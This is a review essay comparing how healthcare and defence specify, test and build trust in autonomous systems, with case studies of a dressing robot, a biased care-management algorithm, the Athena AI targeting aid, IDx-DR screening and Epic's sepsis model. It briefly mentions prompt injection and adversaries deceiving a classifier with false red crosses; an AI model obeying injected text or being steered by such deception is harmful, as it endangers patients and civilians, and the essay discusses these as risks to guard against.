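# Trustworthy Autonomous Systems in Healthcare and Defence: Methods, Case Studies and What Transfers Between the Two

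## What trustworthy autonomy means in medicine and in defence

An autonomous system carries out part of a task, including choices within it, without a person directing each step. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, work out insulin doses and drill bone. Armed forces use them, or plan to use them, to forecast aircraft repairs, analyse intelligence, clear explosives from roads and, most contentiously, attack targets. In both sectors an error can kill, and the people who rely on the machine often cannot see how it reached its output. For these reasons, researchers have hoped that one sector could borrow from the other. But patients and soldiers encounter these machines under very different conditions, and what can be borrowed depends on those conditions.

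### Degrees of autonomy

Definitions of autonomy vary in strictness. *Trusted autonomous systems in healthcare* (Hesketh, 2021) adopts one from the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a research body, which describes a system of software, machines and people "able to take actions with little or no human supervision". This definition allows for some supervision. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition is stricter. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) quotes its requirement that the system understand "high-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, although oversight may still be present. Krause also reports that NATO held in 2016 that no complex system was truly autonomous yet, and preferred to speak of systems with autonomous capabilities.

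Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this grading to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. Parasuraman and colleagues later separated the type of function from the level of automation. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, lists the functions as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can acquire and analyse information entirely by itself yet have no part in carrying out the decision.

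Three levels of autonomy are enough for comparing medicine with defence. At the lowest level, the machine, usually called a decision-support system, advises and a person decides. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* gives the example of a tool that classifies a picture of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The doctor weighs that classification against her own assessment of the picture. *Trusting Machines?*, a conference report by Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2021), includes a military example from Air Vice-Marshal Tamara Jennings of the Royal Air Force: software that would predict when an aircraft needs maintenance and whether the work will be intermediate or heavy.

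At the next level up, the machine acts while a person supervises. Some surgical robots tie knots or drill bone automatically once the surgeon has supplied every parameter, according to *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*. The equivalent in defence is a drone swarm with a human guide. The Ministry of Defence hopes for resilient swarms of low-cost machines. In one project at the 2021 conference, drones search a disaster area while a person steers the exploration and helps with urgent decisions, which swarms handle badly. A supervisor who must approve each action is "in the loop", while one who watches the system act and can stop it is "on the loop".

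At the highest level of autonomy, the machine acts alone. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) describes software that could interpret medical images without a clinician reviewing them. Adaptive flight control, a research topic, would be a military example because the controller adjusts to an attack, such as the loss of GPS, in real time, leaving little time to ask a human for permission. Autonomous weapon systems belong at this level by definition, since once activated they can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

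Few medical systems reach the highest levels of autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) classified the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023 by level of autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, using the same five-level scale, puts 86% of cleared robots at Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement, and 6% at Level 3, where the robot performs a whole task under the surgeon's supervision. In 2021, Hesketh expected full autonomy in healthcare to be far off, and for whole jobs that still seems about right. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) finds no system that runs a whole clinical workflow, from image to follow-up appointment, by itself. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared no autonomous prescribing service. "We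 don't like autonomy here," says one interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026).

Narrow functions are another matter, and here the vocabulary becomes treacherous. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes by which US doctors report their services. Its panel has accepted 43 codes for AI services in fields that include ophthalmology and insulin dosing, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The guide to those codes, AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the panel revised in May 2026, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software presents data without interpreting it, and augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score. Autonomous software draws its own conclusions, at one of three levels:

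- Level I recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must accept or reject it.
- Level II acts after leaving the doctor a reasonable opportunity to stop it.
- Level III starts treatment and continues unless a doctor steps in.

At Level I, the system gives advice. Trevor Taylor, a professor of defence management, divided military AI at the 2021 conference into analysis, decision prescription and action, and said that autonomy was rare at the level of action. A US doctor can therefore report a service as "autonomous" that Taylor would have classed as decision prescription. Anyone transferring a practice between medicine and defence has to compare what the systems do and ignore the label.

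Some authors would drop the single label. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend or explain; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and answers for them. Krause makes autonomy in defence depend on three variables: the command relationship between operator and machine, the kind of decision that people delegate, and the machine's sophistication and reliability. Reliability is an odd variable to include because a machine can act entirely alone and still perform badly, so autonomy and trustworthiness need separate terms.

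### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy if it deserves reliance for a stated task under stated conditions. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, whether or not it deserves it. Clinicians may follow a poor tool, for example because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other available evidence. Soldiers may leave a good tool switched off. Krause ties both failures to how much freedom the system is designed to have. Users may over-trust a system that has wide freedom to act but little ability, while a capable system with too little freedom ends up under-used.

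Trust calibration means matching reliance on a system to how reliable it is in the case at hand. Michael Nix, a clinical scientist at Leeds NHS Trust, told the 2021 conference that the aim was a correct level of trust in every AI-supported clinical decision. Calibrating trust for each decision seems right, because a tool that performs well on average can still be wrong about a particular patient.

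It is harder to say what makes a system worth relying on. Under the Hub's definition, which Hesketh quotes, a trustworthy system is designed, engineered and operated in ways that bring about good outcomes and limit harmful ones. The definition also lists contributing factors, from robustness and explainability to regulation and human values. It is uncontroversial, but it gives an evaluator few grounds for failing a system. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners from defence surveillance, banking, telecoms and other fields converged on a plainer standard, predictable outcomes. Generative AI fits that standard poorly because its outputs are probabilistic. Predictability is also not enough by itself, since a program that misses the same kind of tumour every time is predictable.

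*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of US workshops, adds that an argument that a system is safe is useful only in its intended context, with the environment, assumptions and threats that it took into account. A system is therefore trustworthy only for a particular use in a particular setting, which is the most important condition to consider when borrowing between medicine and defence.

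In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed a widely used account of trust between people in organisations, based on three qualities of the person being trusted. Ability is competence at the task, integrity is keeping to principles the truster accepts, and benevolence is wishing the truster well. A patient might trust a surgeon who operates skilfully, is honest about the odds and wants the patient to recover.

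Keith Dear, who directed AI innovation for defence and national security at Fujitsu, objected at the 2021 conference that integrity does not carry over to a machine. He said people should base their trust on what the machine can and cannot do. He also warned that when people overestimate a machine, follow it blindly and see it fail, their trust falls sharply and is hard to rebuild.

The objection seems right, and it probably applies more widely than Dear suggested. A program has no principles to keep or betray. It has no goodwill either, so benevolence should be dropped for the same reason, and Naiseh and colleagues record no argument for keeping it. That leaves ability, the only part that testing can measure directly.

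The other two still apply, but to the people around the machine. Jonathan Ives, a bioethicist at Bristol, observed at the same conference that patients trust health professionals partly because of the legal framework around the profession and because its members consistently show competence and ethical conduct. An autonomous clinician would have no professional association and no liability. For Krause, too, trust in a system depends on trust in its owner, its inventor and the organisation that issues it. On this view, a patient who accepts a program's diagnosis also relies on the manufacturer's honesty and the regulator's diligence, and a soldier relies on the manufacturer and the chain of command.

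### The British programme and the 2021 conference

Much of the direct comparison between healthcare and defence comes from one British research programme. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, put £33 million into Trustworthy Autonomous Systems in 2020, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* lists £11.7 million for the Hub and £3 million for each of seven planned research nodes. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* announces the start of six. Southampton led the Hub, with King's and Nottingham as partners. Each node had a theme that applied across sectors, such as trust, responsibility, resilience or security. The policy reviews by Hesketh and Krause, which came out of the Hub a month apart,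 each covered a single sector.

The Hub and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, brought the two sectors together at a conference, "Trusting Machines? Cross-sector Lessons from Healthcare and Security", from 30 June to 2 July 2021. The opening panel, on AI and national strategy, included an NHS surgeon alongside strategists. The second day covered the NHS AI Lab, procurement, law and ethics, and whether understanding a machine leads to confidence in it. On the third day, researchers presented their projects in separate workshops for healthcare and defence.

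Naiseh and colleagues summarise those talks and projects but do not test whether any practice works in the other sector. The audience asked Tony Young, the surgeon, what lessons the NHS could bring to the wider community. He replied that the NHS's broad population of staff and patients could help to create AI and so an inclusive culture. Kenneth Payne of King's College London answered the same question by discussing the failure of algorithmic A-level grading during the pandemic. Neither man named a method that one sector had taken from the other.

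Topcu and colleagues were more definite a year earlier. They count defence and health care among the sectors that face similar barriers to assurance, but they also say that assurance needs a major rethink for autonomous systems and warn against merely re-purposing existing practices. Both claims are expert opinion from workshops, and they are in tension with each other.

### Differences on which transfer depends

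A practice's success in a hospital depends partly on conditions that people there can take for granted. Seven of those conditions differ in defence.

| Condition | Medicine | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the patient, whom the system exists to help | Own forces, civilians, and the enemy, whom a weapon exists to harm |
| Consent | Patients can usually agree or refuse; emergencies are the main exception | Targets and bystanders do not consent; service personnel act under orders |
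| Adversary | None in most clinical tasks, though attackers can go after data and software | An opponent who tries to jam, deceive or destroy the system |
| How soon and how surely people learn the outcome | Hours to years, through tests, records and follow-up | The immediate result is often easy to see; the wider consequences are slow to appear and open to dispute |
| How often the task recurs | Often many times a day, on broadly similar cases | Daily in maintenance and logistics; seldom in combat, and under changing conditions |
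| Secrecy | Privacy law limits the sharing of records, but researchers publish methods and results | Classification limits the sharing of data, methods and failures |
| Who regulates | A civilian body separate from maker and hospital, such as the FDA for devices | Largely defence ministries and armed forces themselves, within national and international law |

The most important difference between medicine and defence is who can be harmed and whether they have consented. A patient who relies on a medical system is also the person it endangers, so the patient's own interest provides some check on which risks are acceptable. A weapon can endanger people other than the operator who relies on it. The operator may have good reason to trust a missile even though it endangers civilians nearby, and a survey of the operator's trust would not account for those civilians.

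How fast a sector can learn depends on how well it knows the outcomes of its work. Taylor distinguished the output of a military operation, its immediate progress, from the outcome, its consequences, which he thought much harder to measure because political views affect the assessment. If forces destroy a bridge, for example, that is the output, but historians may still be arguing decades later about whether it shortened the war. In medicine, the outcome can be easier to establish. The surgeon Tim Underwood described in the same session a tool that predicts from a biopsy slide whether a patient with oesophageal cancer will respond to chemotherapy, and clinicians can check that prediction against the patient's response. Taylor also pointed to limits on experimentation in defence, and the economist Pippa Malmgren said that data sharing was uncommon there, so the sector has fewer results to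 learn from and shares them less widely.

The table describes typical cases, but there are exceptions. Predicting aircraft maintenance is a military task, but it resembles reading scans more than choosing targets in two ways: it recurs constantly, and a mechanic can open the engine to check the prediction. A hospital whose software is under attack has an adversary, as is typical in defence. Whether a practice can transfer between the sectors therefore depends at least as much on the task as on the sector, although the sector can still matter because a military aircraft's maintenance log may be secret.

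Research on digital twins gives some evidence that the two sectors also have different concerns. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical thing, such as an aircraft or a patient's body, that exchanges data with the original in both directions in real time. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026), in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, searched three databases for review papers and kept 156 whose abstracts dealt with trust. They tagged each abstract for seven kinds of trust problem and read 40 of the papers in full. Governance and regulation drew the most attention in most fields, but ethics and privacy drew more in healthcare. Reviews in aerospace and defence highlighted human factors, such as operators who misread an output or respond too slowly, and often treated trust as a result of rigorous engineering that needs no separate discussion.

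The contrast is plausible, but there is little evidence for the military half of it. Only one of the papers that Lam and colleagues read in full covers aerospace and defence, and it concerns energy management in drones. Their tag counts are based on what abstracts mention, which may differ from what goes wrong, and classified work would not appear in the databases. They also class healthcare as "human-centred" and defence as "safety-critical", though a patient's digital twin that recommends the wrong treatment is also a safety problem. They take from earlier work the premise that solutions from one field may not transfer readily to another, and do not test it. They do suggest that the methods safety-critical fields use to keep data intact, traceable and open to audit could inform the design of digital twins elsewhere.

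## Stating what a system may do and where it may do it

If a system deserves reliance only for a stated task under stated conditions, someone has to write these down in what engineers call a specification. It describes what the system must do, what it must never do and where it may operate, in enough detail for a tester to tell whether a particular machine complies. Mistakes in the specification are serious because they carry over into later safeguards, such as tests and automatic cut-offs, which can enforce only the limits it states.

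### From a task to measurable requirements

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) describes how Baxter, a two-armed robot, would help someone get dressed. The project aimed to help people with disabilities put on shoes and jackets, and hospital staff put on surgical gowns. The paper sets out the task as a sequence in which the user agrees aloud, the robot finds the garment, grasps it, holds it in position and dresses the user, and the user confirms that the job is done.

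The operating envelope is the set of users, places, inputs and conditions for which designers specify and test the system. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) recommends deploying autonomous systems only within a "safety envelope" that has clear boundaries and human oversight at critical points. The boundary is hard to draw for a dressing robot because people vary so much. Sanja Dogramadzi, a co-author of the dressing study, said in a 2021 conference talk on assistive robots, summarised by Naiseh and colleagues, that no two users are the same and that one user's needs change over time. The researchers whose work she presented divided the robot's surroundings into people and other agents, objects, terrain and ambient conditions. A military designer would have to add an opponent, who has good reason to push the machine outside its envelope.

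After defining the task and envelope, the Baxter team looked for hazards by drawing the robot's actions as a flowchart with 20 steps. For each step, they used five guide words to ask what would happen if the robot skipped it (omission), did it when it should not (commission), did it too soon (early) or too late (late), or got a quantity wrong (value). They graded each answer on a scale from no hazard, through annoyance and bruising, to a sprain or worse. They analysed the user's mistakes with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between parts that are each working properly.

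The team counted 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors. The first number is a poor measure of how dangerous the robot is, since applying five guide words to 20 steps will produce about a hundred entries for any machine. A second researcher who reviewed the analysis found that it had missed harm to pets or relatives within the robot's reach, and the effects of months of use. The team therefore proposed a sixth guide word, "periodically", so that a clinician could ask whether too much help was making someone dependent. An engineer working alone would probably not think to ask that. Keeping a list of hazards also has a practical use, since accident investigators consider whether the causes were foreseeable, according to Rhodri Morgan of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

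Developers then have to turn hazards into measurable requirements. Some of Baxter's requirements are good examples. The robot must respond to a voice command in under a second, locate the user to within 5 millimetres and track a limb that moves by up to 200 millimetres. Others are too vague to test without guesswork. For instance, the robot must grasp the garment "correctly" and detect dressing errors from "force limitations", for which the list of requirements gives no figure.

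The missing force limit matters most, because harm depends on how hard the robot presses, where and for how long. Existing standards were little help because most treat contact between robot and person as a hazard to avoid, whereas a dressing robot has to touch the person it dresses. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues want future standards to make safe, continuous contact a performance requirement. *Vision-based vs. IMU-based upper-limb pose estimation in assisted dressing*, a paper from July 2026, still describes safe physical interaction as a central challenge.

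The last part of the specification covers when the system must stop or hand over control. Industrial robots usually rely on an emergency stop, but if a dressing robot freezes while someone's arm is halfway down a sleeve, or while she is leaning on it for balance, the stop may cause the injury it was meant to prevent. Each stage of the task therefore needs its own safe state, such as letting go of the jacket or holding still until the user has regained her balance. Military machines also need safe states that suit the task, because a drone cannot switch off in mid-air and a mine-clearing vehicle that halts under fire blocks the road for everyone behind it.

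A system can hand over to a person only if someone is there to take over. A factory robot usually has a trained operator nearby, but in a private home the only person there may be the user, who needs the robot's help to get dressed.

### When behaviour comes from data

All these steps depend on designers knowing what behaviour they want before they build anything. Machine learning changes that order. At the 2021 conference, Subramanian Ramamoorthy, who studies trust in autonomous systems at Edinburgh, described the change as a shift from "specification to design" to "data to specifications".

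To build a program that looks for cancer in scans, developers give it thousands of images that radiologists have labelled "cancer" or "no cancer", and it adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. The labels give the right answer for each image, but nobody has specified which features of a scan should count, or what the program should do with an image from an unfamiliar scanner. The developers find out afterwards where the program works and write the operating envelope to fit. Part of the specification then describes what they happened to build, so it cannot show that they built the right thing.

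Ramamoorthy added that discussions with stakeholders become much harder under these conditions. This is easy to believe, because a surgeon can far more easily point out what she disagrees with in a written rule than in a million images.

The system being specified usually does not change after deployment. According to the National Engineering Policy Centre, developers of the healthcare systems in use in 2023 "locked" the model before deployment, so it did not keep learning from patients. The Centre concludes that a locked system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. This is true of most image classifiers but not of generative AI, whose outputs are probabilistic. A specification for generative AI therefore has to cover a range of possible outputs for each input.

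Letting the data determine a system's behaviour and writing the limits by hand is more workable than writing all the behaviour by hand. The latter would not solve the problem, because people also write bad rules, as the target-classification rules of the Patriot air-defence missile showed. The hand-written limits specify which inputs the system must refuse, which errors matter most and how often each may occur. AMLAS, a York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, builds on requirements of this kind.

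### Specifying the wrong goal

At the 2021 conference, Marion Oswald, a lawyer at Northumbria University, warned that people should not assume a technology's output answers the question they need answered. Her example came from the film *The Hunt for Red October*, in which acoustic software meant for geological activity classifies the sound of a submarine as a natural event, and a human operator works out what it really is.

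US health systems have made the same mistake with real patients. They use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs will get extra help, such as closer care coordination. They want to know who is sickest, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product that instead predicted who would cost the most.

Cost is an imperfect stand-in (a "proxy") for illness. Sick people tend to need expensive care, and every hospital records its bills, but Black patients in the United States have less access to care, so less is spent on treating them. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, puts the average gap at $1,801 a year. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients whose scores automatically qualified them for help, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic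 illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ordinary testing could easily have missed this. The proxy performed well by some measures of accuracy, and a tester who compared predicted with actual costs would have been satisfied. The fault was in the specification, so testing the system against that specification would not have revealed it.

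*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a paper from July 2026, cautions that the finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. This is fair, but the centre was probably not unusual. According to the business school Chicago Booth, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The new target is still a proxy, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

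The 2026 paper suggests that the failure may stem from a lack of knowledge among data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians. It would be simpler to write the real goal next to the quantity the model predicts and require someone to justify the difference than to educate all three groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a similar question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

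The question would be just as useful in defence. A model trained on past strikes, for example, would learn whom analysts chose to attack, which is not the same as who was a lawful target. But the question would often be harder to answer. Obermeyer's team could compare the scores with medical records, which measured illness separately from cost. Armed forces often lack a separate measure of what they were trying to achieve, and any they have may be secret.

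### Athena AI and the Australian method

Ethical principles are harder still to specify, because "responsibility" has no unit of measurement. Australia's defence scientists made one of the more practical attempts. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, report on a workshop that brought 104 people from 45 organisations to Canberra in 2019. Participants posted claims that a reasonable person could accept or reject, along with evidence for and against, which ranged from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed research. The organisers sorted the results into five "facets", each with a question:

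- Responsibility: who is responsible for the AI?
- Governance: how do people control it?
- Trust: how can people trust it?
- Law: how can they use it lawfully?
- Traceability: how do they record its actions?

The organisers also produced three tools. Developers use a checklist to describe the military context, the decisions the AI supports and how it works with its operators. A risk matrix lists actions for each ethical risk, with a deadline and a responsible person. The third tool is a full legal and ethical assurance plan, which the contractor writes for large programmes above a certain level of ethical risk. None of this was official policy when the report appeared.

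Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in a case study that shares the report's title, describe how these ideas worked on a real product. Athena AI is a targeting aid from an Australian company of the same name. It looks for signs of surrender or injury, non-combatants and protected symbols, such as a red cross on a hospital roof, and alerts the operator that a person or object cannot be a target. The project began in 2018, before the workshop, and some of its methods fed into the report. The team proceeded as follows:

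1. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios that called for difficult decisions on limited intelligence. Academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them, and the team derived the first user interface and software rules from them.
2. Philosophers, lawyers and human-factors specialists discussed how AI could support the laws of war and what that would look like in code. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in the light of the AI's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers.
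3. Engineers and military personnel worked through the Data Ethics Canvas, a civilian worksheet from the Open Data Institute. They considered, for instance, what would happen if the training data was biased or the system mislabelled something.
4. The team entered the resulting risks in the matrix and reviews them at every milestone, to see which it has dealt with and which need watching.

This process is useful because it turns a principle into a task for a particular person. Traceability, for example, became the ability to trace every neural network back to its training data, its results on unseen video and the standard it had to pass. However, the matrix is flawed. Developers using Devitt and colleagues' version estimate the risk "to the project objectives" of leaving an issue alone, and a danger to civilians may pose very little risk to those objectives.

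It is much less clear whether the process made Athena AI safer. "Improved ethical decision making" was a core performance indicator from the start, yet Roberson and colleagues report no results for it and do not say how often the classifier misses someone who is surrendering. Independent evaluation was still to come. The authors include Bornstein, of Athena AI, and staff of the government-funded research centre that helped to design its ethical framework. They credit the process with business growth. A second trial of the method, the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study*, concerned a command-and-control system that was only "envisioned". So far the evidence shows that a team can follow the method, but not that following it makes a system safer.

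The best decision by Athena AI's developers may have been to keep its task small. Devitt and colleagues point out that software can enforce a law only if the law is clear enough to write as rules, and that laws are often unclear even to people. A classifier can learn to recognise a red cross, but Athena AI leaves a person to make judgements such as whether the likely civilian deaths are out of proportion to the military gain. Their report calls this kind of design "MinAI", in which the machine rules out some impermissible acts but does not try to determine which acts are right.

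Even when a classifier's task is small, operators can dangerously misunderstand its output. If it gives no alert, it has found no sign of protected status, but a hurried operator could take that as permission to fire. Opponents can also abuse the protection given to medical vehicles. Fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan packed ambulances with explosives, and an enemy who knew how the classifier worked could paint red crosses on ammunition trucks.

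The guide words from the dressing robot would also help with Athena AI. An omission would be a missed white flag, and a late alert would be one that came after the missile was launched. The scenarios and workshops may have covered such cases, but Roberson and colleagues describe no step-by-step search of the system for them. Borrowing the method from assistive robotics would take little work. The military version would need an extra guide word for deception, because the original five cover unintended failures.

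### Military principles in a hospital

Some ethical principles for AI in medicine also come from defence. In *Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues, some of whom worked in US military medicine, adapted principles from the US Department of Defense and NATO for programs such as ChatGPT in healthcare. They argue that people in both fields make fast decisions about life and death, and that the military principles come with practical definitions. They also say that the principles have succeeded in the military, but their source is a magazine article by Kathleen Hicks, who was then the US deputy secretary of defence and so not a neutral judge.

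GREAT PLEA is a proposed set of nine principles: governability, reliability, equity, accountability, traceability, privacy, lawfulness, empathy and autonomy. Six have a counterpart in at least one of the military lists. No counterpart was found for privacy, empathy and autonomy, which draw instead on guidance from the World Health Organization.

Of the six principles, reliability changes least between defence and healthcare. Developers must define the clinical use and test the system for it. Oniani and colleagues add that the system should be at least as safe as human decision-making alone, which is close to a measurable requirement. The military version of governability requires that people be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. In a hospital, they must also be able to do so without disrupting patients' care, which is the same problem as with the robot that stops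 halfway up a sleeve.

The principle of lawfulness changes almost entirely in healthcare, because health and liability law replace the law of armed conflict. Equity expands from reducing bias to giving everyone a fair opportunity to reach their best possible health. The care-management algorithm would fail that standard no matter how well it predicted costs. But the paper does not specify how to measure fairness, so a developer could choose a convenient measure and claim to have met the principle.

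Oniani and colleagues also discard two topics that hospitals need. They list adversarial AI and human-machine teaming among the military concerns that are unsuitable as a basis for principles in healthcare. Yet elsewhere they warn about prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a program's instructions, and about clinicians who trust AI too much or too little.

The largest addition is the patient, who under the principle of autonomy should receive care that fits their values. Clinicians should also be able to treat patients as they see fit, and the AI should not interfere with either aim. The two aims can conflict, for example when a doctor wants to use the AI and the patient objects. Consent would settle many such cases, but it is not one of the nine principles. To require it, a hospital would have to specify when staff tell the patient about the AI, how they record a refusal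 and what care the patient gets instead.

Defence is also concerned with privacy and consent, and the Australian workshop discussed both. Participants worried that AI could combine anonymous staff surveys with personnel records and identify who had complained. They also accepted that national defence sometimes requires keeping information from the people it concerns, which a hospital would find much harder to justify. The workshop discussed the privacy of defence personnel, however, and nobody asks the people Athena AI observes for their consent.

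Oniani and colleagues say that enforcement is outside the scope of their work, so they offer a list of subjects for a specification. Medicine has many such lists. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review from November 2025, covered 673 studies that discuss ethical principles. Only 44 developed a particular clinical application, and only one of those tested its model in real time, which it did outside the clinical workflow.

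Hospitals could therefore learn more from Athena AI's working methods than from the wording of military principles. A risk matrix with an owner and a deadline for every entry would suit a hospital well, provided that the risks it listed were harms to patients. A hospital would also have the advantage of being able to invite its patients to the workshop, whereas the Australians had to rely on lawyers and philosophers to think about civilians in a future war.

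## Testing before use: clinical trials and military trials

Tests show how far a particular machine does what its specification requires. Medicine and defence both test in stages that become more realistic, more expensive and more dangerous. They differ most at the final stage, where a hospital can compare patients whose doctors use a machine with patients whose doctors do not, but an army cannot run a similar comparison with a weapon in a war.

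### From stored records to live patients

Developers of medical AI usually begin with a retrospective test, running the software on stored records with known outcomes. This is inexpensive and endangers nobody, but the records often come from the same hospital and scanners as the training data. External validation repeats the test on data from places or periods not used to build the model, and can reveal that the model has learned patterns specific to one hospital. Next, in silent running, the software processes live patients' data but clinicians do not see the output. This shows developers whether the software can handle missing entries and late laboratory results.

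In a prospective trial, researchers recruit patients under a plan they fixed beforehand, and staff use the system roughly as they would in practice. If the researchers also randomly decide who works with the system and who works without it, they can tell whether the system changed anything.

Performance can drop sharply along the way, as it did with IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten primary care sites. (A pivotal trial is the main basis for a regulator's decision.) Existing staff at each site had four hours of training and then photographed the participants' eyes. The software, which the developers had locked before the trial, gave a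 result without a doctor looking at the images. Expert photographers also took wider, stereoscopic pictures and depth scans of the same eyes, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin used to grade the disease.

The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, was 87.2% after statistical adjustment, against a preset target of 85%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears, was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The FDA then authorised IDx-DR for adults like those in the trial, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

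An almost identical version had achieved a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Sensitivity probably fell partly because, in real practice, novices took the photographs and the researchers had less scope to select convenient cases. But the trial also used a stricter grading standard. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same flat images that the software received, whereas the Wisconsin graders had stereo images that covered more than twice as much of the retina. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without knowing the standard behind it. Earlier studies that used the same standard as the trial had found that ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases.

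The trial has weaknesses. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. Forty participants lacked a complete reference grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The paper lists IDx, the manufacturer, among its affiliations. The trial also measured whether the software was right, not whether patients kept their sight, which depends on their seeing a specialist and receiving treatment.

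Some later trials have measured more than accuracy. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in ACCESS, a randomised trial, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. The usual test for authorisation is still accuracy against a reading centre. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested a rival product in much the same way, in three studies with more than 1,200 patients. Several of them work for the company that makes it.

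### The sepsis model and a misread number

Hospitals do not always wait for such trials. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it adequately.

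Researchers at the University of Michigan checked Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 stays in their own hospital and published the results in 2021. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5, a perfect model would achieve 1, and Epic's model achieved 0.63. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred.

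The lawyer Marion Oswald used this validation in her 2021 conference talk as a warning about predictive tools. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (33%), including 183 (7%) whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time. The summary by Naiseh and colleagues mistakenly gives 183 as the total number of patients with sepsis that the model identified.

The conference report therefore makes the model look almost five times worse at detecting sepsis than it was. But 183 may be the more useful number, since doctors were already treating the other 660 patients promptly. Staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospital stays to reach each of those 183 patients.

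Epic's own evaluation had found better performance. One of the Michigan researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient fell ill. Michigan's result may not hold at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations of the model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

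Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version beat the old one at every site. The researchers suggest that one reason the old version was weaker is that it used antibiotics as a predictor, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

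The improvement is real, but the hospitals still needed to test the model locally. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37, so a threshold copied from one to the other would have worked badly. The 60% also overstates the share of cases caught, because Wong and colleagues, on Epic's advice, left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the same setting would catch only about 42% of all cases there.

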